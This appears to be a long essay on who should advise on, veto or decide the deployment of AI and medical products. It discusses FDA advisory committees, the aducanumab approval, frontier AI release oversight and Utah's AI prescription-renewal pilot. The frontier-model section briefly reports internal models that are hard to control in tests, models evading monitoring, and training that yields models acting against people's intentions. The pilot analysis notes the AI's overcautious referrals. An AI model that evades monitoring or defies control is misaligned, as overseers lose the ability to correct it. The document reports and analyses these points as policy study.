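People who argue over whether practitioners should "have a say" often have different powers in mind. A group can have the right to hear about a decision in advance, advise on it, get a public answer to its advice, block the decision, or make it.

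| Power | What it guards against | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Hear in advance | Surprises, like the feature that the charity behind Tessa knew nothing about | Officials who treat silence as agreement |
| Advise | Technologist overreach, because someone from the field can object in time | Officials who pick agreeable advisers or ask them the wrong question |
| Get a public answer | Officials who quietly drop advice | Stock replies, and a pile of objections from whoever has the most time to write them |
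| Block | Harm that nobody can undo | Domain-expert capture, and delay that nobody has to justify |
| Decide | Muddle, where everyone advised and nobody is responsible | Overreach by whoever holds the power |

A veto needs the most care because it lets a group block a system but not force anyone to launch one, and people who would have benefited from a blocked system rarely find out.

Each added veto stops more bad proposals but also blocks more good ones. Suppose that nine in ten proposals are good, and that each group with a veto independently stops half of the bad ones and wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones. Four such groups let only 6 per cent of the bad proposals through, but they block 34 per cent of the good ones. Compared with a single veto, the three extra vetoes stop about four more bad proposals in every 100 submitted and block about 22 more good ones. They are worth having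 only if a bad launch does at least five times as much harm as losing a good one. That is plausible for software that helps to set bail, but unlikely for software that books meeting rooms.

A city can limit the drawbacks of vetoes by tying each one to a question that its holder is qualified to answer. Engineers could stop the housing software if it leaks applicants' addresses, and caseworkers could stop it if it ranks more than an agreed number of urgent cases too low when the city tests it on old applications. Neither group could block it just because it would rather have no software. A block could lapse after 30 days unless the council votes in public to keep it. The council, which answers to voters, should make the final decision.

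### Choosing drug advisers

The United States has long divided these powers over new medicines. The FDA can stop a company from selling a drug. Before deciding, it can put questions to one of its roughly 30 committees of outside advisers. The advisers usually discuss the questions and vote in public, but their vote doesn't bind the agency.

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the committees get their members. The FDA generally invites nominations and appoints members for up to four years, though the commissioner can also pick people directly. Each of the two committees that consider opioid painkillers has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each may also have an industry representative, who can speak but not vote.

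The FDA can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. An agency that chooses half the voters for each case could stack the vote, but these figures don't show that the FDA did. Its later action matched the majority view of the temporary members in 88 per cent of cases and that of the permanent members in 81 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

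Before each meeting, members must declare financial interests linked to its topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If staff find a conflict, they either exclude the member or grant a waiver, for example because the committee needs that person's expertise. The FDA sent 496 invitations for 17 opioid meetings between 2018 and 2025, and members sat out 15 times. One member received a waiver despite owning stock in two competing firms. Over roughly the same period, members of the cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers. Those waivers might reflect lax standards, or a field in which most specialists have worked with drug companies. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

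In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove industry employees from its advisory committees where the law allowed. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* points out that this would change little, because the law requires most of those seats and the people in them don't vote. A non-voting seat is a sensible way to use someone who has both knowledge and a stake in the decision. The housing supplier's data scientist could likewise sit with the city's advisers and correct their mistakes about the software, then leave the voting to them.

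Members of the public can speak at the meetings too. According to HealthDay, patients and their families gave 48 per cent of the 1,481 statements at meetings on drug approvals between 2015 and 2023, and most speakers supported approval. GAO found that the drug company had paid the travel costs of a few speakers at the opioid meetings. A committee can learn from the statements what living with an illness is like, but not how many patients want the drug.

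### Following the vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched 88 per cent of the votes they could compare. Earlier studies of other periods found that the agency departed from the advice 22 and 28 per cent of the time.

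Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Committees backed 71 per cent of new drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 78 per cent. Two bodies choosing at random at those rates would agree about 62 per cent of the time. Daval and colleagues also caution that high agreement doesn't prove influence. The advisers may persuade the agency or predict what it was going to do, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants.

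The FDA approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that a committee had backed and a third of those that a committee had voted against. A year after the vote, it had approved only 12 per cent of the rejected drugs. Those it eventually approved typically waited nearly two years, by which time the company may have had better evidence. The FDA usually didn't ask the committee to look at any new evidence. When it did ask again about six drugs that a committee had first rejected, the committee backed all six.

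*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this reluctance as a way for the agency to avoid scrutiny. Daval and colleagues' figures can't show a motive, but they show that the FDA seldom goes back to advisers who recommended waiting to ask whether it should now approve the drug. Committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results on selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both drugs before the results arrived.

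### The Alzheimer's drug

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears plaques of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both large trials of the drug because an independent analysis concluded they were unlikely to succeed. It later argued that further data from one trial showed a benefit at a high dose, but the other trial still counted as a failure.

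*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The two then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA's statisticians doubted the evidence, and the staff report concluded that the document didn't adequately represent their views. The FDA's internal review also found that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed so much.

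The committee met in November 2020. According to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, ten of its 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained. An internal FDA council also responded unfavourably in April 2021. The agency then switched to *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement expected to predict whether patients benefit. The measurement here was the amount of plaque. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021, after reviewing it under this route for three weeks.

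*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* notes that the FDA had not asked its advisory committee whether a reduction in plaque was an acceptable stand-in for cognitive benefit. The agency based its decision on that question rather than the one the members had voted on, and three of them resigned.

The FDA had the authority to overrule its advisers, and there was a respectable case for doing so. People with Alzheimer's could argue, as the AIDS activists had, that they couldn't wait for longer trials. But the agency made that case after the only public hearing was over, when it could have reconvened the committee to consider it. It also approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages.

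Other bodies could also refuse the drug. Regulators in Europe and Japan turned it down in December 2021. Biogen had expected Medicare, the American government's insurance for older people, to cover more than 85 per cent of its target patients. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to people in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. Medicare's decision did far more than the committee's vote to limit how many people took it.

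### Advisers nobody calls

The FDA also decides whether to hold a meeting. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55 per cent of drugs approved in 2010 went to a committee before approval, compared with 6 per cent in 2021.

The FDA's advisory committees voted only seven times in 2025, and the agency went against three of those votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Between 2020 and 2024 it had gone against 16 per cent. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9 per cent of the time, so the drop in meetings is stronger evidence of a change than the disagreements are. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that committees reviewing individual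 drugs were redundant and created a lot of work for companies and the agency. Committee meetings on drugs resumed on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap, with two cancer drug applications.

Meanwhile, the FDA had started to hold "expert panels", which critics called one-sided. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that a decision to remove warnings from hormone treatments for menopause was "based on" one of them. Daval and the physician Aaron Kesselheim question whether such panels are lawful under the act that governs federal advisory committees, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a private press conference in March at which a senior official anonymously criticised an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. In the past, the agency would often have taken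 such a dispute to a public meeting, where the company and patients could have answered.

A housing department could do much the same by calling its advisers only when it expects them to agree. A rule that sets when they meet, such as before launch and before any major change, takes that choice away from the department.

### When advisers make policy

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise American regulators, Jasanoff found that these advisers routinely settle questions that evidence alone can't, such as how much proof of harm is enough. They negotiate with one another and with officials over where the science ends, and the outcome is then presented as science. Jasanoff thought this negotiation often helped because it produced advice that the different sides could accept.

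That makes it hard to tell advisers to stick to the facts. Whether less plaque is "likely enough" to mean a slower decline is partly a scientific question about the brain and partly a question of how much doubt patients should bear. A committee can answer both parts if it says which is which. The agency can then accept the scientific answer and openly disagree with the other, and readers can see that it hasn't overruled the science.

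### Panels for Europe and the United Nations

Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and ultimately require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel has none of these powers, and the Commission may decide not to act. But the panel can raise a danger without being asked, which is an advantage over the FDA's committees.

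The 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research in reports that may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. They can't inspect a company or order it to do anything. Their influence comes from how they describe AI, which is what the critic Eryk Salvaggio objects to.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". The EU's law dropped that phrase but still called AI systems "designed". The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention anyone who builds them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this definition into their policies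 and lose sight of who is responsible.

The worry is reasonable, though the panel's report also says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The older wording was also flawed, because a chatbot can pick up a goal nobody defined, such as pleasing whoever grades it. Still, wording matters in practice. If a city's contract says the software "learns" who is urgent, people can easily forget that somebody chose last year's files for it to learn from, and that somebody else could have chosen differently.

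### Frontier models

These arrangements are hard to apply to the release of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A sepsis alert has doctors and nurses who know the work it will affect. A frontier model has no such established group of practitioners, because it will write code, answer medical questions and help both locksmiths and burglars. Security specialists and teachers can each judge a different part of the risk. Most knowledge about an unreleased model also stays inside the company that built it, and the company usually pays or picks its outside advisers, as OpenAI did with its council on users' wellbeing.

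Employees therefore know the most. Mills (2026), in a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources. They said that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that those models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

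The report relies on anonymous sources rather than a survey, and worried employees are more likely to call a journalist, so it can't show how common the view is. But staff who own shares would normally gain from a launch, which makes their doubts more believable. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) describes a researcher, Coxon, who resigned over safety after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The example is imperfect because Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, a competitor, and he reported seeing no compromise on safety at Anthropic so far, only pressure that could lead to one.

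Employees can warn, leak or resign, but nothing in these accounts shows that they have a right to a public answer, let alone a veto. With each release, a company could publish how many of its safety staff had advised against it and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would take little work, and the company would find it hard to falsify the numbers or reasons for long.

Each company currently judges itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities. The same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Each company may have been right about its own models, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the two had applied the same standard.

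A rule that covers only releases would also miss internal use, which is a deployment decision too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and other work, with no plan to sell it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The EU's rules mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so a purely internal model may fall outside them.

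### A speed limit and its speedometer

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. Under the proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

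OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as the measure for a limit. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. The square root of the product of these probabilities is one quarter, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity.

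Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own losses, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures:

- Loss misses whatever a model gains in the second stage of training, when it learns by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
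- A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse and the model stayed as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into the second stage, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

This is a technical dispute, and technical experts are the right people to have it. Kaplan works for a rival of OpenAI, but readers don't have to trust Kaplan on the point about GPT-4.5, because others can compare the published losses with how the models perform. Deciding how far past human ability is too far, and how well a company must understand a model before going further, means deciding how much risk everyone else should bear, which is a question of values. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it,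 each company would adopt the limits and commit itself not to cross them, so the public would have no power to block a company's decisions and no certain right to know about them.

Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of AI models before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That would give a veto to a government that answers to voters. The government would need its own engineers with access to the models.

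The outside evaluators whom Amodei promised to admit could supply some of that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will come from several organisations, check safety practices and report incidents. This gives them a right to know and to tell others, which is useful even without a veto, but the company decides whom to let in. In *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face warns against an official list of approved evaluators that shuts out everyone else. Such a list would have excluded Sharon Maxwell, who found Tessa's dieting advice. Ghosh would let members of the public submit reports, as people do with software bugs.

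### Making advisers and deciders answer

Holst and Molander describe several ways to hold experts accountable. Officials can set rules for how experts work, have other people test their conclusions, and appoint groups whose members think differently. They can also require experts to state what they don't know and decline to reappoint those with poor records. These measures all apply to the advisers, but the aducanumab case suggests that the person who receives the advice needs rules too.

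The housing director should publish reasons with the decision that address the question the advisers answered. If those reasons change afterwards, the advisers should see the new ones before the launch. The director should also reply to each dissent, as the council would to a citizens' panel. The reply should give the volunteer a claim to check, such as "we expect this less than once a year, because caseworkers will read every form that mentions a partner", rather than "we considered all views".

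People may argue less frankly when their discussions are public. Holst and Molander cite a proposal to keep experts' discussions confidential and publish the information the experts relied on. The housing panel could meet in private, then publish its conclusions, any signed dissents and a list of the evidence. Whoever runs the panel should also publish the members' interests and the rule for excluding someone, since a declaration of interests is of little use if readers don't know which interests would disqualify a member.

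Every permission also needs a review date that suits the product. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to finish the trial that would confirm whether aducanumab helped patients, but housing software might change several times in one year. The council could let its permission expire after six months, so that the software stops unless the council votes to renew it. That vote could take place only after someone has compared each adviser's predictions with what happened.

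## A worked case: Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah officials and Doctronic signed the agreement permitting the pilot on 23 and 24 October 2025. It was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Officials had more than ten weeks to tell the medical board about it before the state announced it on 6 January 2026. In November 2026, after the original 12 months had ended, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

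### What the state agreed to

Suppose a patient runs out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Under the agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, the patient opens an account, proves who they are and photographs the old bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that records prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit standard guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise a doctor takes over. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees a label showing that an AI made the renewal.

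A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI can renew about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
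| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Later descriptions differ from this. Nonalgorithmic reports that phase one covers the first 250 requests *in each group of medicines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two. The terms may have changed, since the AI office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

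The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI must reach before phase two. The state told the board that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", which is a vague standard. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described the general problem to Tanner, saying nobody knows whether 95 per cent accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80, or 70.

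The licensing division also promised not to enforce some of its professional rules as long as Doctronic kept to the agreement. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to step in. That left two state offices with nearly all the authority to decide.

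### A general objection and a specific one

The medical board's letter of 20 April asked the state to suspend the pilot, but it didn't name any drug that worried the board's members or any result that would have satisfied them. The state refused because a doctor was already checking every renewal. Officials also complained in a footnote that Utah's open-meetings law allows a board to issue such letters only from a public meeting. They offered to let the board look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them.

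Refusing to suspend the renewals in April was reasonable for phase one. Doctors checking an AI miss some of its mistakes, as the trials with heart sounds and skin disease showed, but a suspension would have removed little risk and stopped data collection. The board had a stronger case about phases two and three, when patients would get their pills before any doctor reviewed the renewals.

On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board's chair, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

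Objections to particular drugs had more effect. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, officials responded to public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards by proposing to remove flecainide from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in people with damaged hearts. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the officials proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal, and that patients see a doctor at about 90 days and have current blood tests on file.

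The doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list before launch had persuaded the state to remove several riskier drugs, but flecainide stayed on it. The board was right that it should have seen the proposal first, and flecainide's place on the list is stronger evidence for this than anything in the board's letter.

### Should the AI see patients' records?

Most of the memorandum concerns health records. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a blood pressure drug, but not that their kidneys have started to fail. Officials compared three options:

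- **A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can get the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free video appointment.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one or the other. Patients may decline both, and Doctronic records why.
- **C:** Nothing changes.

The officials chose B. One of their arguments was that ordinary renewals don't involve much checking either. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking a doctor. But the officials admitted that there is limited national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. They also pointed out that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that past records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

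Their argument that records would add little is weaker. They wrote that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum gives as an example of why kidney tests matter. It also includes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which officials wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

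Officials also worried that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. But those people could still have had the free video appointment, so option A would have excluded only patients who had no record available and refused the appointment. Some of them might have good reasons, such as a job with no private place to talk, and option B will at least show what those reasons are. Whether to turn these patients away in the meantime is a value question, and the office did not report asking any of them before it decided.

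### What happens to 1,000 requests

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare give them as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended a renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
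| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second was satisfied | 43 |
| Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| **The AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thought the AI was overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97 per cent agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. That figure is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors accepted, 698 out of 720. The first doctor accepted 91 per cent of the renewals. Counting the cases that the AI passed on, the first doctor agreed with 848 of its 1,000 decisions, or 85 per cent.

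The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If another doctor had reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, and had questioned 59 of them (9 per cent, the first doctor's rate), then 596 of the 720 renewals (83 per cent) would have satisfied both doctors. Some disagreement between doctors is normal, so neither 83 nor 97 per cent is the AI's true accuracy.

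The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer has an obvious interest in reaching phase three, since $4 pays for very little of a doctor's time. They also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention fainting, and the AI's questions didn't bring it out, the AI and both doctors would have approved the pills. Agreement between the AI and the doctors can't reveal this kind of mistake, which is the kind the board was worried about.

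The numbers are also small. If the results cover about 250 requests, the 22 in the table represents only five or six real cases. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to about 45. With 190 drugs, there is also little more than one patient per drug, so we may learn very little about blood thinners from a good overall result.

The system was overcautious in 87 cases, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Suppose that tuning it released 50 of the 87, along with five of the 193 cases that doctors did want to see. Ten patients would get their pills sooner for each one who missed a check that a doctor thought necessary. That might be a good trade for allergy tablets but a bad one for blood thinners. As with the hospital's alert threshold, the answer depends on how much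 worse it is to miss a necessary check than to delay a renewal. The state said it welcomed overcaution for now and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

### What a clean record can show

About three months into the pilot, the state reported on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. The *rule of three* is a simple way to estimate how much reassurance that gives.

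Suppose that a share *r* of patients suffer a serious incident, and that one patient's chance doesn't affect another's. The probability that *n* patients in a row have none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

**(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 250 patients and no incidents, the rate could be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no incidents among 250 patients is only about one in 20, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher.

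| Cases without an incident | Where the number comes from | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Phase two, if the company checks only 10 per cent | 3% |
| 250 | Phase one | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | Phase two, as signed | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | What it takes to rule out more than one in 1,000 | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be close to zero. Renewals by ordinary doctors might not look any better on so few cases. But the table shows why it matters whether doctors check all 1,000 renewals in phase two or only 100.

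The clean record is weaker evidence than the formula suggests, for three reasons. The state knows only about reported incidents, and if half go unreported, the limit for 250 patients doubles to 2.4 per cent. Harm from a missed blood test can take months to appear. Most importantly, a doctor approved every renewal in phase one, so the record shows how the AI and the doctor performed together and is hardly any evidence of what the AI would do alone.

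Phase three would be poorly suited to discovering a problem. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in two of them. Doctors who check a random 5 per cent would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those mistakes. Over a year, with 24 such mistakes, the chance would rise to about 70 per cent, but the doctors would still have to recognise the mistake. Reports from pharmacists and patients might reveal the problem sooner.

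The state's page also acknowledged that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. People had described advantages such as service at any hour and in several languages. In the memorandum, officials cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a quicker renewal wouldn't help. To estimate how many lives the service could save, one would first need to know how many of its users would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

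### Who answered which question

| Question | Kind | Who answered it | Who could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone trick the AI? | Technical | Outside testers, who found weaknesses | Pharmacists, who know what people lie about |
| Which drugs are too risky? | Clinical | Doctors and pharmacists whom the state chose | The medical and pharmacy boards, before launch |
| Do patients tell a chatbot less than they tell a doctor? | Both | Phase one can't answer this | Patients, and doctors who call some of them afterwards |
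| What result is good enough for phase two? | Value | The agreement gives no figure | The boards, patients and elected officials |
| May patients refuse to share records? | Value | The AI office | People without a regular doctor |

Officials judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, despite the weaknesses outside testers found. That may be right, but it is probably quite common for patients who aren't trying to break the software to hide a side effect so they don't lose a drug. A pharmacist might have suggested testing for that. Pharmacists can also do checks that the AI can't, such as taking the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026).

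Patients are the most obvious gap. In its reply to the board, the state said it consults medical specialists, public health experts and regulators about health proposals, but didn't mention patients. Under the agreement, patients can complain and, in phase three, fill in a satisfaction survey. The state also invites comments on its website, but none of these channels reaches people who wanted a renewal and gave up.

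Many people who ask Utah's AI service for a prescription renewal may not get one through it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter at most. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and KUER published them in October. In the May results, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, but the two figures probably count different things. Some people may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check or changed their minds. Knowing the reasons would be useful, because a service meant for people who struggle to see a doctor could be losing those people at the first step.

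### Overreach, capture and what each side got right

The best example of technologist overreach is Doctronic's use of its own test. In its application, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that both founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* uses the 99.2 per cent to promote the renewal service. But a new sore throat is a different problem from ten years of high blood pressure, and the state warns in its own memorandum against treating urgent care and long-term illness as equivalent. Oskowitz is a doctor, so the company read too much into the score despite having medical expertise.

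The board showed one of the signs of capture. If doctors often approve renewals from a queue, the board held the AI to a higher standard than its own profession by demanding a fresh assessment each time. It could have addressed this concern by checking a few hundred ordinary renewals in Utah to see how often the doctor had looked at recent tests. But its members' specific criticisms led officials to propose changes, and it asked for a suspension "pending further discussion" rather than a ban. That looks more like caution than an attempt to protect a trade, though the members could have had both motives.

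The AI office also has an interest in the outcome. It rightly says that it has no financial stake in Doctronic, but its job is to run experiments like this one, and a failure would embarrass it. That is another reason to want reviewers who work for neither the company nor the office. The office had begun an independent review by the time the pilot was seven months old. In November, Nonalgorithmic still attributed both the 97 per cent figure and the claim of no adverse events to Doctronic.

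Utah was right to start with a doctor checking everything, to publish the agreement and the results, and to insist on comparing the AI with the care people actually get. It was wrong to leave the board out and to start without saying what result would count as success.

### What Utah changed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to have learned from its first agreement, with Doctronic. Under Doctronic's terms of service, the company could not "be held liable for medical malpractice", and damages were limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May officials proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals made under the pilot. In October the state went further with Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms may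 not exclude liability for harm that its AI causes, and Nolla must show them to the office before launch. All parties must sign any change to the plan, and the state vets the outside auditors who receive its data.

Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a doctor approves every acne prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample. By the rule of three, 100 cases without serious harm would still be consistent with a serious harm rate as high as 3 per cent. That would be far too little evidence for blood thinners, but it is more defensible for acne creams.

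*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's pilots now include Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The projects also cover physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

On 24 November the AI office and a state legislator published a draft law for 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician judged the specific output before it reached the patient, with the time, information and authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, wouldn't count. Phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot would therefore have no meaningful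 review, and systems without it could run only under a temporary agreement with the state. The companies that control those systems could face malpractice claims like any other health care provider.

This is close to the board's position on who should check a renewal, but the draft keeps the exception the board objected to.

### Powers that would have suited each group

Of the five powers, the medical board asked for something close to a veto over the whole pilot, and the state offered it a chance to advise. A narrower power would have suited the board better. Before the state signs an agreement, the medical and pharmacy boards could have 30 days to remove individual drugs from the list, with published reasons. The AI office could restore a drug only by publicly answering those reasons. This would probably have dealt with flecainide before the first patient used the system, without letting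 doctors veto a competitor.

Technical testers should be able to block a new version until they have tried to trick it. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes big changes to an approved product without facing the same scrutiny again. Pavelle hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe. Both the testers and the boards should review each addition, since good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence of how the system would handle injections.

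Doctronic's staff know the system best and should explain it to everyone else, but they shouldn't choose who evaluates its decisions. The state could have doctors with no tie to the company review a random sample of all the AI's decisions, including those Doctronic's doctors accepted. It could also have nurses phone some patients a month later to ask about symptoms they never reported to the AI.

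Patients could help set the pass mark for phase two, the value question the agreement left open. A small group might include someone who takes several long-term medicines, someone who lives hours from a clinic and someone harmed by a bad renewal. They wouldn't need to understand the software, but they would need to know that in about 22 of every 1,000 requests the AI recommends a renewal that neither reviewing doctor accepts, and what might happen to those patients. They would also need to know how many people run out of their pills because they can't get an appointment, a number Utah doesn't have yet.

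The AI office and the licensing division would still decide, and the office would publish the pass mark before seeing the phase one results. Otherwise, after seeing a result of 91 per cent, officials could easily conclude that the target had always been 90.
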